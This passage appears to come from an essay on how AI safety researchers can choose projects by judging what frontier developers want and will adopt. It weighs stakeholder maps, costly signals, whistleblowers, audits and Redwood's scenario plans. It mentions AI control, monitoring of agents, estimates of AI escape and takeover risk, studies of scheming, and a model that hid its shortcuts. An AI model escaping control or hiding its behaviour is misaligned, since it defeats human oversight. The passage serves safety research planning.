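Supporters of following demand can point to research that already goes unused. Bengio and colleagues write that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that better methods will not be enough without stronger incentives to use them. They describe the science of preventing AI-generated images of child abuse as comparatively mature, and say the main obstacle is getting everyone to adopt common standards. Another detection method would add little there. Similarly, American cities mostly used the results of their own trials when those results could improve a letter they already sent.

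People inside the target organisation also know practical constraints that outsiders don't. UK AISI plans to study the systems of the organisations that would have to carry out its advice on hacking, so that the advice is realistic. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, note that cost, limited staff and the difficulty of fitting a fix into existing systems can stop organisations from adopting it. A researcher who talks to an organisation's engineers first may avoid building something those engineers cannot install.

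The case for filling gaps is that the research companies and governments want will often happen anyway. Delaney and colleagues warn funders against duplicating work that companies will do, and recommend funding different research. Several public funders have adopted this principle. UK AISI asks applicants to its Challenge Fund for research that would not otherwise happen, and Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* lists a similar condition for an ARIA programme.

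Both arguments fit into a simple estimate:

expected contribution = benefit if used × chance of use × chance that nobody else would do it in time

Suppose two projects would be equally beneficial if a company used them. The company wants the first and has a 60% chance of using it, but there is only a 10% chance that nobody else would do it in time. Multiplying these chances gives a score of 0.06. The second, unwanted project has a 10% chance of being used and an 80% chance that nobody else would do it in time, so it scores 0.08 and is slightly better. If its chance of use were 5%, it would score 0.04 and the first project would be better. These numbers are invented, but they show why neither low demand nor a lack of other people doing the work is enough to decide whether to do a project.

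Demand can also change, sometimes because of the research. AI control, which aims to prevent harm even from a model that is misaligned, is a good example. Delaney and colleagues found no company papers on it by July 2024, and knew of only one paper anywhere that described itself in those terms, from Redwood Research. They expected companies to take more interest if outsiders showed that it worked. Two years later the American government made control a third of its programme, and OpenAI was paying for automated monitoring of its own agents during training. Redwood would have missed this opportunity if it had studied only what companies were publishing in 2023. (More capable agents would probably have created some of the demand anyway.)

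Control also fits what companies want better than safety by design does, because it lets them keep their existing models and add protection around them. The most promising gaps may therefore be problems that companies haven't worked on but whose solutions they could adopt without rebuilding their models.

### Who pays, and who has access

A researcher who tries to match demand may end up studying only what companies will tolerate. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff reviewed papers before publication. Most comments from outside the research team were about how a paper would look, and the bar was much lower for claims about AI's benefits than for claims about its dangers. He said the process "definitely shapes what projects people are even willing to take on", because nobody wants to spend months on something the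 company may not release.

This is one anonymous person's account of one company, but a count of papers would not reveal the effect he describes. If reviewers block one paper in ten and researchers who hear about it avoid the subject, far more than a tenth of the research could be missing. Jacob Hilton, who worked at OpenAI from 2018 to 2023, remembered more freedom. He told Transformer that he was "relatively well-insulated" and that there was room for research without a commercial use, though he suspected that this had become harder. Companies also still publish some embarrassing results, such as Google's account of accidentally training a model to hide its shortcuts.

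Access to models can influence outside researchers even when companies don't review their work. David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that many researchers feel they must join a company to work on the best models. Some company staff, however, say they have little more access than academics. The American programme may help, because it will give university teams powerful models and computing power, but it is not fully independent, because companies helped choose the problems.

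Companies also help pay for outside research. In February 2026, the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* put funding for the British institute's Alignment Project at more than £27 million, for 60 projects in eight countries. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth, and Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business also contributed. Mia Glaese, a vice-president of research at OpenAI, said the field needed "independent teams testing different assumptions and approaches". That is a sensible reason to fund outsiders, and an answer to the charge that companies want only research they control.

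There is no public evidence that these companies steered the grants. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Research Agenda* deliberately favoured areas that the institute thinks the safety community underrates. However, UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* suggests that applicants look for ideas in lists by Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Redwood. Applicants could easily choose topics from those lists to improve their chances, even though the fund welcomes other ideas. Shaping research plans around one public fund is also risky, because the government had expected a second round in summer 2026, but UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* now describes a similar programme as unlikely this year.

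Commercial interests can also influence a list of priorities openly. Gekker and colleagues asked more than 20 leaders in industry, government and other organisations to rank work on AI security. A standard for top-quality red-teaming came out as one of the most cost-effective items. Three of the paper's authors work for Irregular, a company that sells red-teaming to AI developers and governments, and the paper discloses that Irregular could profit. The leaders did the ranking themselves, and independent reviewers knew about the conflict when they checked the paper. But Irregular's staff helped to design the interviews, and people who already buy or sell security services may readily see value in more of them.

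Philanthropic funders are a different source of influence on research. According to Transformer, its own main funder, the foundation Coefficient Giving, has given more than $205 million to work on advanced AI since January 2024. Many people in the field live in London or around San Francisco, and funders, non-profit staff and company researchers are often friends or former colleagues. Transformer's sources thought people generally handled the resulting conflicts of interest in good faith.

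In such a small field, a few people's enthusiasm can set the agenda. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called the surge of interest in one form of interpretability "misguided" and attributed it to Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. The interpretability researchers Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe noted in 2024 that academics had also been drawn in by demand from students for advisers and from funders for people to fund. Interpretability later proved useful for inspecting models, so a subject popular with a company's leaders can still be worthwhile, but that popularity makes the number of people working on it a poor measure of its promise.

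Companies and researchers can be biased in opposite directions. A company's reviewers may hold back a paper that makes its model look dangerous, while a researcher who already fears catastrophe may read too much into a model's odd behaviour. Transformer quotes a group of researchers who criticised studies of "scheming" AI for such over-reading, comparing the studies with old claims that apes had learned language. We can't assume that the two errors cancel out, because they affect different papers. Outside reviewers could catch an exaggerated result, but they can't review a study that a company never let its staff begin.

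## How can researchers find out what an organisation wants?

Published papers, budgets, lobbying and public scorecards all leave considerable doubt about what a company wants. Researchers have other methods, most of them borrowed from fields such as development aid, diplomacy and accounting, where people have used them long enough to learn how they can mislead.

### Mapping the people involved

Stakeholder mapping starts with a list of everyone who can affect a decision. Mitchell, Agle and Wood (1997), in *Toward a Theory of Stakeholder Identification and Salience*, proposed that managers decide whom to listen to by three attributes: power, legitimacy and urgency. Stakeholders have power if they can make a company do what it otherwise wouldn't. Their claim is legitimate if people generally regard it as proper, and urgent if it is both important and pressing. Managers give high priority to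 stakeholders they believe have all three, moderate priority to those with two, and low priority to those with one.

Researchers can use this theory to work out how they look to people inside a company. A university group that can detect deception in AI models usually has only legitimacy, so its emails get low priority. If a model then deceives a customer and the incident makes the news, the group's claim also becomes urgent. A regulator with a legal deadline has power as well as legitimacy and urgency.

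Khurram, Pestre and Charreire Petit (2019), in *Taking stock of the stakeholder salience tradition*, reviewed 57 studies of the theory and found that hardly any had examined whether managers judge these attributes correctly. A manager could easily underestimate a small group of critics. The theory is also about whose claims managers notice, and they may notice a claim and still reject it.

Enrique Mendizabal and Ben Ramalingam designed a more direct tool, the Alignment, Interest and Influence Matrix, in 2007 at the Overseas Development Institute, a British think tank. Users place each actor by how far it agrees with a proposal (alignment) and how much time, money and public attention it gives the issue, for or against (interest). They then mark the most influential actors. Mendizabal's *The Alignment, Interest and Influence Matrix (AIIM)* tells users to rely on evidence of current behaviour,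 and to plot an actor outside the matrix if they have too little evidence. MERICS's *The Alignment, Interest, Influence Matrix (AIIM)* (2026) includes a worksheet where users also record the reason for each placement.

The proposal has to be specific. Suppose researchers want Congress to pass a law by the end of 2027 requiring every American frontier developer to let independent auditors interview its staff and read its records of compute use and launch decisions. A first draft of the matrix might look like this.

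| Actor | Alignment | Interest | Influence | Evidence | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's leaders | High | High | High | Dario Amodei called for evaluators with "employee-like access" and for mandatory outside testing | Medium (statements) |
| OpenAI's leaders | Uncertain | High | High | The company backed a bill requiring outside evaluators, but its president helped to fund a campaign against AI regulation | Medium (conflicting) |
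| The White House | Low | High | High | It kept its own tests voluntary, and President Trump said he opposed "any form of robust regulation" | Strong |
| Andreessen Horowitz | Low | High | Medium | It helped to fund the campaign against the sponsor of a state AI safety law | Strong (money spent) |
| Members of Congress who don't work on AI | Possibly high | Low | High as a group | Many British lawmakers supported regulation once briefed, but had few staff | Weak (another country) |
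| Developers' lawyers | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | None in public | None |

In *Analysing key policy actors with the alignment, interest and influence matrix (AIIM)*, Mendizabal suggests a strategy for each corner of the matrix. The researchers would form an alliance with Anthropic's leaders and try to interest the members of Congress. They would try to change the minds of the White House and Andreessen Horowitz, perhaps by presenting audits as a defence against hacking, or try to limit their influence. They would also need to find out what the lawyers think, because lawyers would negotiate the auditors' access.

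Mendizabal recommends splitting an actor that is hard to place into smaller groups. The White House row probably needs splitting, since officials at CAISI, the government's testing centre, may want more access to companies than the president is willing to demand.

The matrix can make an organisation look more motivated than it is. Anthropic's leaders appear in the most favourable corner because of what they have said and written, which required little sacrifice. They might support audits only until an auditor recommends delaying a launch. It would help to add a column listing the largest sacrifice each actor has made on the issue so far. For this proposal, Andreessen Horowitz, which opposes it, would have a more impressive entry than Anthropic.

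In *Understanding stakeholders and political networks*, a guide for diplomats and aid workers, Piron and Mwamba (2026) warn that a well-designed diagram looks authoritative even when its contents are guesses. They advise users to treat each map as a hypothesis, record how strong the evidence is, and update the map every quarter. They also recommend inviting people with different viewpoints. If everyone filling in the matrix works in AI safety, they have probably all heard the same rumours about OpenAI.

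### Costly signals

Diplomats have long used costly signals to judge whether a government would defend an ally or is bluffing. Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (2020) sorted these signals into four kinds, by when the sender bears the cost and whether that cost depends on what the sender does later. Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner applied the four kinds to AI in *Decoding Intentions* (2023), published by CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University.

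| Kind of signal | When the sender pays | Does the price depend on follow-through? | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | Yes, the sender pays only if it breaks its word | A public commitment to test models |
| Sunk costs | Now | No | Building large testing facilities |
| Instalment costs | Later | No | Keeping account of how data centres use AI chips |
| Reducible costs | Now | Yes, the sender can recover some of the price by following through | Investing in models that people can interpret more easily |

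A public pledge binds a company only as far as its audience is willing to punish it for breaking the pledge. When Anthropic dropped its unconditional pause pledge in 2026, some readers complained, but the company still sold shares to the public later that year. Anthropic could break the pledge without serious harm to itself, so making it was a weaker signal of what the company wanted than it seemed in 2023.

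Instalment signals have a different weakness, because the sender may stop partway through. OpenAI's 20% compute pledge was an instalment signal, and the company reportedly never delivered the full amount. Quek points out that such a promise may need a penalty for stopping to be credible.

He also tested which signals people find credible. For three of the four kinds, only expensive signals were more convincing than free ones. The exception was reducible costs, where even low costs helped. But these experiments measured what convinces observers, which may differ from what separates sincere senders from insincere ones. An AI company that invests in interpretability may recover the money through a better product, which makes the investment a reducible cost, so observers may be too easily impressed by it.

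Imbrie and colleagues discussed two signals from AI companies. OpenAI published a long system card when it released GPT-4 in March 2023. Researchers liked it, but the release of ChatGPT four months earlier had overshadowed it by setting off a rush among competitors. Google, for example, created a fast track through its internal reviews. OpenAI had meant ChatGPT as a modest research preview, and probably didn't think of it as a statement about safety. Rosenstock (2023) argues in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* that companies can't choose which of their actions others read as signals.

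The other example was Anthropic's decision not to release its chatbot, Claude, until another company had released a similar one. Imbrie and colleagues counted the lost revenue as an instalment cost and thought the delay made Anthropic's commitment to safety more credible. In an interview reported in Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT*, Amodei said the decision had lost the company its lead in consumer AI.

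Anthropic lost a lot by holding back its chatbot, but it may not have expected to. Even OpenAI did not foresee how popular ChatGPT would be. A sacrifice is evidence of a company's motives to the extent that the company expected the loss, and in 2022 Anthropic could reasonably have expected to lose much less than it did. A company might also hold back a chatbot because the product isn't ready or because the company lacks the chips to serve customers.

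Anthropic held back another model, Claude Mythos Preview, in April 2026. According to the University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap*, it published a 244-page system card but gave access only to selected technology partners, so that they could strengthen their defences before other developers had models as good at hacking. Anthropic gave up sales to everyone else, but it also avoided blame for any attacks, and the announcement advertised how capable its models were. Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* says a cynic would ask why Anthropic went on to release a model called Fable if Mythos was so dangerous. The newsletter itself finds Anthropic's actions understandable and only its way of justifying them unusual.

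Rosenstock notes that a company in a competitive industry can send some signals without changing its behaviour, but that costly signals may make it uncompetitive. If the companies that make the largest sacrifices fall behind, those still at the frontier will mostly be ones that made smaller sacrifices.

### The quarrel over *Decoding Intentions*

Toner was on OpenAI's board when CSET published the report in October 2023. The report praised Anthropic for avoiding the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT seemed to have caused. The Federal Trade Commission was investigating OpenAI when Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, phoned Toner to say that the report could cause problems. She called it academic and offered to apologise to the board. Altman accepted, then emailed OpenAI's executives that he had reprimanded her. This account comes from a New York Times article that the Honolulu Star-Advertiser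 reprinted as *Inside OpenAI’s crisis over the future of artificial intelligence*.

The people involved disagree about what happened next. According to the article's sources, Altman told other directors that fellow director Tasha McCauley wanted Toner removed. McCauley called this "absolutely false", and OpenAI said Altman remembered the conversations very differently. Hetzner (2024), in *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*, quotes Toner as saying Altman lied to other directors to push her out. According to The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle*, Altman admitted to being "ham-fisted" but not to being manipulative, and saw the dispute as a normal boardroom debate.

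The board dismissed Altman on 17 November, and he returned within five days. The paper was only part of the reason for his dismissal, because by Toner's account the directors were already discussing whether to fire him. The essayist Gwern, in a comment reposted by Willison (2023), thought the paper was a pretext for removing Toner, which would have given Altman a temporary majority to appoint new directors.

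Altman's anger is weak evidence of OpenAI's motivation, since most chief executives would object to a director praising a rival in print, however much they cared about safety. The quarrel is more informative about the people who interpret such signals. Toner knew OpenAI well because she sat on its board, but that position also gave her a conflict of interest and exposed her to retaliation. An analyst who didn't face these problems would probably have understood the company less well.

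### Interviews and surveys

In interviews, staff can describe things that never appear in a company's announcements, such as which requests its leaders turned down. Ali and colleagues learned from interviews that one director had never consulted his company's fairness team. Interviews are much less useful for estimating how common something is, because people who decline to take part can differ from those who agree.

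Ali and colleagues approached more than 150 people and interviewed 25. Suppose 15 of the 25 (60%) had said that their leaders put launches before safety. The share among all 150 could then be anywhere from 10%, if nobody who declined agreed with them, to 93%, if everyone who declined did. Interviewing more people from the same willing minority would hardly narrow this range. The people who declined because of confidentiality agreements may be the ones who know most.

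Interviewers can get better answers by asking about decisions instead of attitudes. An employee asked "Does your company take safety seriously?" may answer out of loyalty or resentment. If interviewers ask about the last launch that somebody tried to delay, who decided and how long the delay lasted, a second interviewee can confirm or dispute the answer. Researchers can also test what people will give up to get something, as Hjort and colleagues did when they let Brazilian officials give up lottery tickets for research findings.

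In governments, the answer can depend on which official researchers ask. Piron and Mwamba recommend treating a minister and the civil servants in the same ministry as separate actors, because their interests differ. A civil servant may describe the official policy accurately without knowing whether the minister would fight for it.

Four of the nine companies in the latest AI Safety Index did not answer its survey, which could mean indifference, legal caution or a shortage of staff. Researchers could try to tell these apart by sending each company a similar questionnaire on a harmless subject. A company that answers it but ignores the safety survey is probably avoiding the topic.

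Joint public statements by staff are also hard to interpret. During the crisis over Altman's dismissal, more than 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter saying they might leave unless the board resigned. Ilya Sutskever, who had voted to remove Altman days earlier, was one of them. Some signatories must have admired Altman, but others may have feared for their jobs, their shares or their standing with colleagues, and researchers can't tell from the letter who had which motive.

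### Resignations and whistleblowers

Resignations are stronger evidence than survey answers because a person who resigns gives up a salary, and often much more. When Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, he wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He knew the company's decisions from the inside, and his complaint about computing power matched what anonymous sources told reporters. But he joined Anthropic, a direct competitor, within the month.

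Few of his colleagues spoke up, partly because, as Hetzner describes, OpenAI's exit agreements barred departing staff from criticising the company. Anyone who broke the agreement stood to lose their vested shares. Jacob Hilton wrote that he had signed one, and promised not to reveal that it existed, only so that he could keep his shares. Altman said the company had never taken back anyone's shares, and that he hadn't known about the clause and was embarrassed by it. But the clause could keep people quiet even if OpenAI never enforced it.

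Daniel Kokotajlo, a safety researcher, refused to sign and gave up his claim to the shares. His willingness to make that sacrifice means he very probably believed what he said, but he could still have been wrong about the company.

Speaking out can also bring legal pressure. Robison (2023) reports in *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced* that Toner said a lawyer for OpenAI had tried to intimidate her.

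These pressures make silence hard to interpret. Suppose 20 employees know that their company ignored a serious warning, and each independently has a 5% chance of saying so publicly. The chance that nobody speaks is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. If legal protection for whistleblowers raised each person's chance of speaking to 20%, that would fall to about 1%. A law like California's SB 53 therefore makes disclosures more likely, and also makes silence better evidence that the company didn't ignore such a warning.

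Departures can also look more significant than they are. *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reported on 16 February 2026 that safety researchers had publicly quit both OpenAI and Anthropic in the past week, warning of risks. Anthropic's weakened pause policy took effect eight days later, but the timing alone is poor evidence that the two events are linked. To judge whether a cluster of resignations is unusual, we need to know how many people normally leave. If two companies employ 200 safety researchers between them and 15% leave in an ordinary year, somebody will leave about every 12 days. In 2024, by contrast, OpenAI reportedly lost about half of some 30 people who worked on long-term risks, whereas a 15% rate would have meant losing four or five in a year.

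Employees who leave and speak out are not typical of those who stay. Contented employees have no reason to write a farewell letter, and a company with a thousand staff will nearly always have a few with a grievance. Those who stay may be biased too, because they may hold valuable shares. Former staff are most useful when they describe a particular decision that others can check. Toner and McCauley may be right in their broader claim that self-governance "cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives", but they were directors who lost a dispute with the company's chief executive.

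### Small test requests

Researchers can test what a company cares about by asking it for something small and seeing how it responds. For example, they can privately report a flaw in a model's safeguards and record how long the company takes to reply, to fix the flaw and to tell its customers. No published study seems to do this systematically for frontier developers.

A fast response may show only that the company has a well-staffed security team. It helps to report two flaws that are about equally dangerous, one easy to fix and one whose fix would make the product slower or more annoying. Suppose company A fixes the easy flaw in 3 days and the awkward one in 20, while company B takes 10 days and 27. B is slower at everything, but the inconvenience adds 17 days at both companies, so the test gives no reason to think that B cares less. If B had taken 90 days over the awkward flaw, or never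 fixed it, that would be a sign of lower motivation. (The researchers would still have to allow for the engineering work, which might be harder at one company than at the other.)

A company that spends a week patching a reported flaw might not make a larger sacrifice, such as delaying a launch by a month. It may also have a commercial reason to fix the flaw, because customers dislike flaws. A company may treat reports from researchers it recognises better than reports from strangers, so some reports should come from people it has never heard of.

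Testers also run legal risks, because looking for flaws can breach a company's terms of use. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends "safe harbours", rules that protect people who test in good faith and follow established practice. A developer that offers this protection gives up some control over who examines its products, so whether it makes the offer is useful evidence of what it wants.

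### Audits with access to private records

An auditor could read a company's emails to find out what happened inside, which an outsider who times the company's replies has to guess. Brundage and colleagues propose that independent auditors verify developers' safety claims using information that companies keep private, including compute allocation, governance records and interviews with staff.

OpenAI's history suggests why the records matter. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, Altman told the board in late 2022 that a joint safety committee with Microsoft had approved three controversial enhancements to GPT-4, but Toner, a director, later learned that it had approved only one. If a director with a legal duty to oversee the company can be given a wrong summary, an outside researcher relying on a press release is in a far worse position.

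Brundage and colleagues want audits to check whether safeguards exist and work, but the same records would also help researchers measure a company's motivation more closely than any other method. An auditor could list each safety measure that staff proposed, how much time or money they expected it to take, and what the company's leaders decided. If the leaders accepted a measure that delayed a launch by two weeks but refused an equally useful one that would have delayed it by five, the longest delay they would accept for that reduction in risk would be between two and five weeks.

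Such audits are mostly still a plan. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance. The lowest is the best current practice, in which auditors rely heavily on what the company gives them. At the second, a proposed near-term goal for the most advanced developers, auditors would see more private information and examine the company as a whole. The two highest levels are not yet feasible, and an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the top level. Developers can now strongly influence when an assessment takes place, what it covers and whether anyone publishes the results. Some contributors to the proposal work for organisations that evaluate AI models, such as METR and Apollo Research, which could gain work from it.

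Even an auditor with complete access to a company's records can get the wrong impression. Staff who expect a refusal may never make a proposal, so the records would contain mostly modest requests, and the acceptance rate would make the company look more receptive than it is. Managers who know that an auditor will read their messages may settle difficult questions in conversation instead. Interviews can fill some of these gaps, especially if the auditor chooses whom to interview and promises not to tell the company who said what.

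### How much should each piece of evidence count?

Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that a company is committed to preventing some catastrophe, meaning that it would give up a lot to do so, and a 50% chance that it is indifferent. With even odds at the start, the probability of commitment after seeing some evidence is

*a* / (*a* + *b*)

where *a* is the chance of seeing that evidence from a committed company and *b* is the chance of seeing it from an indifferent one. The percentages in this example are invented.

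| What the observer sees | Chance if committed | Chance if indifferent | Probability of commitment afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A public safety statement | 95% | 80% | 54% |
| No safety statement | 5% | 20% | 20% |
| A costly delay | 40% | 5% | 89% |
| No costly delay | 60% | 95% | 39% |

The statement hardly changes the observer's mind, because most indifferent companies would make one too. Failing to make one is much more informative. Accepting a delay is strong evidence of commitment, but failing to delay is only fairly weak evidence against it, because most committed companies in this example would not accept one.

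The absence of a delay is evidence only if the company had a reason to delay. If there was only a 50% chance that it had one, seeing no delay lowers the probability to 45% instead of 39%.

The result for the delay depends heavily on the 5%. Some indifferent companies would delay a launch because the product was unfinished or they feared a lawsuit. If 20% would, the same delay raises the probability to only 67%. People who disagree about what Anthropic's early restraint with Claude showed may just have different estimates of how many indifferent companies would have done the same.

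Observers can also count the same evidence more than once. If five safety statements from a company were independent, they would together raise the probability that it cares about safety from 50% to 70%. But a company that publishes one statement will probably publish the next four whatever its motives, so the probability should stay close to the 54% that the first statement alone supports.

Comparing what a company says with what it does avoids some of these problems. ControlAI's *Artificial Guarantees* compares statements by the heads of AI companies with what the companies did. One entry contrasts Amodei's support for government testing and auditing with his company's lobbying against such rules in California. However, a campaign group chose the pairs, and a company that cares about safety may support a rule in general but object to one version of it.

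### Why the answer changes

An organisation's motivation can change faster than researchers can measure it. When Anthropic held back Claude in 2022, it was a start-up with no product on sale. By late 2026 it had public shareholders and a multibillion-dollar computing bill. Its early restraint is evidence about the people who ran it then. Many of them still run it, but they now face different pressures. Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to lapse automatically once the assumptions behind them no longer hold, and the same rule would suit findings from stakeholder maps and interviews.

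Different methods reach different parts of an organisation. A test request may reach a conscientious security team, while a product manager at the same company may tell an interviewer that nobody has time for safety. To predict whether the company will adopt their technique, researchers need evidence about whoever would make that decision.

Organisations also learn what observers reward. If investors, recruits and journalists start praising companies for delaying launches, indifferent companies will announce delays too, perhaps for products that were late anyway. In the example above, if the chance that an indifferent company delays rises from 5% to 30%, a delay raises the probability of commitment to only 57%, barely more than a statement does. Auditors can make commitment harder to fake by choosing some of the tests themselves and not announcing them in advance.

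Observers can also discourage companies from being open about safety problems. After Anthropic published disturbing test results for Claude Opus 4 in 2025, Fortune suggested that the reaction might make other companies less open about how their own models behaved. A company that publishes a frightening test result can easily look more reckless than one that never ran the test. If the public judges companies that way, even a company committed to safety has a reason to keep its results to itself.

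## How should a research plan depend on how much the developer cares?

Researchers usually have to choose a project before they know how much a developer will give up for safety, and the developer may change its mind before they finish. Research that suits a company willing to delay a launch by a year may be useless at one that won't let its safety staff slow anybody down. Buck Shlegeris and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research have each sorted scenarios by how much the people in charge are willing to do, and asked what would help in each.

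### Ten worried employees

The most careful developer in Shlegeris's *Ten people on the inside* (January 2025) has to make a safety case, a structured argument that its AI is safe enough to use. He takes "safe enough" to mean a chance below 1% that its AIs escape in the first year of use, and below 5% even if a model tries hard to get round the safeguards. Such a developer needs research that can show how much risk remains. Shlegeris thinks competition will probably keep companies from meeting this standard, but he finds it useful to imagine one that does.

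A "rushed reasonable" developer shares the researchers' fears but is in a great hurry, so it needs safeguards that take little time. A "rushed unreasonable" developer is bad at safety measures and won't put much effort into them. Shlegeris also includes the case of an existential war, in which the people in charge think losing to their enemy would be as bad as losing control to AI. They would accept far greater risks than anyone else, no matter how much they feared AI.

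Most of the post is about one unreasonable company. It claims to care about AI risk, but only ten of its employees take seriously the danger that its own models are misaligned. The company lets people work on projects they care about, so the ten can build safeguards, but they have little authority and must make it easier for the company to tolerate them than to fire them. The safeguards therefore have to use little compute and require almost nothing from colleagues, who would get rid of anything that made their own work harder. A technique can be complicated as long as nobody outside the team has to deal with the complexity.

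Shlegeris gives the ten staff the same three jobs a responsible company would have. They can gather evidence of danger to persuade their colleagues, put safeguards in place, and do alignment research that might produce a model people could reasonably trust with further work. This is an inside strategy, an attempt to influence an organisation through its own staff or by giving it tools and advice it will accept.

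Far more worried people will work outside such a company than in it, so Shlegeris wants outsiders to produce research that the ten inside can use. If the careless company is clearly ahead, more responsible rivals should perhaps prioritise this research over making their own models safer. If several companies are level, the ten should concentrate on preventing a disaster at their own company and leave generally useful research to people elsewhere.

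In 2021 Shlegeris said he would be surprised if laboratories refused even easy techniques. He has since come to see the problem as less about science and more about willingness. *The current bottleneck is political will* (2026), by the head of the think tank CeSIA, quotes him as saying that researchers now know about 40 fairly easy measures that would probably remove much of the danger, but that he expects companies to have the time or inclination to use far fewer of them than he once thought.

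### Greenblatt's plans

*Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) sorts scenarios by political will, meaning how far governments and companies will go to reduce the risk. More political will allows more time for safety work before AI becomes too powerful to correct. Greenblatt also describes a Plan E, for a scenario in which hardly anyone is trying to reduce the risk.

| Plan | Who acts | Time for safety work | What the work is for |
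|---|---|---|---|
| A | Many governments, under a strong agreement | About 10 years | Extensive safety research while AI advances slowly |
| B | The American government, which secures a lead | 1 to 3 years | A concentrated safety effort |
| C | A leading company, which spends its lead on safety | 2 to 9 months | A quick and possibly "janky" handover of the work to AI |
| D | A small team inside a company | Almost none | Getting what research it can from limited compute, and preparing a plausibly safe handover |
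| E | Almost nobody | None | Creating political will |

Greenblatt put the risk of an AI takeover at 7% under Plan A, about 45% under Plan D and 75% under Plan E. He concluded that most effort should go into improving Plans C and D, where company staff and leaders matter most. CeSIA's head objects that this treats political will as fixed, when researchers and campaigners could try to increase it. (His think tank does such work, a conflict of interest that he declares.)

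We can use Greenblatt's figures to compare research with campaigning. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the world ends up in Plan D, and that a research project would cut the risk there by a tenth, from 45% to 40.5%. The project would then lower the overall risk by 2.25 percentage points. Campaigners would have to move about 6 percentage points of probability from Plan D to Plan A to do as well, because each point moved lowers the overall risk by 0.38 points. Greenblatt has since reduced his estimate of the difference in risk between the plans, so campaigners would probably have to move more than 6 points.

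Six points is a lot if Plan A is unlikely. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, on which Greenblatt worked, recommended a detailed version of Plan A in which the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to Rodriguez and Cox (2026), the people who wrote it give Plan A or something like it a 5 to 20% chance of happening, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, sees roughly a 15% chance of catastrophe even if it does. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, quotes Greenblatt as saying that the plan "isn't likely to happen" but seems worth pushing for.

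The plans also call for different technical research. Kokotajlo wants hardware specialists to develop devices that would let countries check whether others are keeping to an agreement. These would be essential under Plan A and nearly useless to ten employees at a company racing ahead. The meanings of the letters have also changed, so anyone using them should say which version they mean. In *AI 2040*, Plan B involves sabotaging rival projects to gain time, and a new Plan S would shut down frontier development altogether.

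### Choosing between a strong measure and an acceptable one

Nobody knows which kind of developer will build the most dangerous models, so researchers have to weigh how well a measure works against how many companies would use it. Suppose measure X would cut the risk from any developer that adopted it by 20%, but only the committed developers, 30% of the total, would do so. Measure Y would cut the risk by 8%, and 90% of developers would adopt it. If all developers pose equal risks, the expected cuts in the total are

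X: 20% × 30% = 6%

Y: 8% × 90% = 7.2%

Y is the better choice, although it reduces risk less than half as much as X at any company that uses it. X becomes the better choice if more than 36% of developers adopt it. If a law raised that share to 80%, X would cut the total risk by 16%.

X can be the better choice even if the law is unlikely to pass. If *q* is the chance that it passes in time, X has an expected cut of 6% + (10% × *q*), which exceeds 7.2% when *q* is above 12%. Two researchers could therefore agree about the companies and still choose different projects because one thinks the law is more likely to pass in time.

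The result also depends on which developers create the risk. If the committed developers are careful enough to account for only 15% of the total risk, X cuts the total by 3%. But if one committed company has by far the most powerful model and accounts for 60% of the risk, X cuts the total by 12%, while Y cuts it by at most 8% even if every developer adopts Y. A researcher who expects a responsible company to lead should therefore be more willing to work on demanding measures.

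The field can work on both X and Y. If the committed developers use both, and the two work independently, those developers' risk falls by 26.4%. If another 60% of developers use only Y, total risk across all developers falls by about 12.7%. *We need breadth first AI safety plans* argues for combinations like this, which still achieve something when some of their conditions fail. If three measures each have an independent 50% chance of adoption, a plan that needs all three has a 12.5% chance of working, while a plan that needs only one has an 87.5% chance.

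### When a low price leads to adoption

The 30% and 90% are invented, and real adoption rates depend on more than how much usefulness a safety measure sacrifices. Shlegeris discussed this in *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* (Redwood Research, June 2026). Researchers often assume that a developer will give up a certain amount of usefulness for safety and will choose the measures that reduce risk the most for that amount. Under this assumption, researchers can help either by inventing measures that sacrifice less usefulness or by persuading the developer to give up more.

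This works for a rushed reasonable developer. It can also work at a company that cares little, if safety-minded employees have some bargaining power. Staff whom the company can't easily replace might threaten to leave, and the company might agree to changes, up to some limit on the total burden. If the employees choose the changes, they will choose the ones that improve safety most within that limit. Because they work there, they can also see whether the company makes the changes it agreed to.

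The assumption fails when the developer is trying to satisfy somebody else, such as a regulator, the public or poorly informed staff. Suppose one measure would cut the risk by 10% and delay a launch by a week, while another would cut it by 3% and delay the launch by two weeks, but a regulator can easily check only the second. A reasonable developer would choose the first measure, but a company that just wants the regulator's approval would choose the second. In that case, a researcher who had spent a year reducing the delay from the first measure would have wasted the year.

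Shlegeris thinks cases like this may well be more important. For these cases, he suggests ranking measures by how much effort it would take to get a company to adopt them. That effort depends on the measure's price, whether outsiders can understand the request, who likes it, and whether anyone can verify the result.

A developer's motivation can even determine whether work does good or harm. Shlegeris points out that helping a reasonable developer make its models more capable could lead it to spend more on safety, because a company that is further ahead has less need to hurry. He adds that the effect is weaker than it looks, since advances soon spread to rivals. At an indifferent company, the same help would only make dangerous models arrive sooner.

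### How much can the ten employees do?

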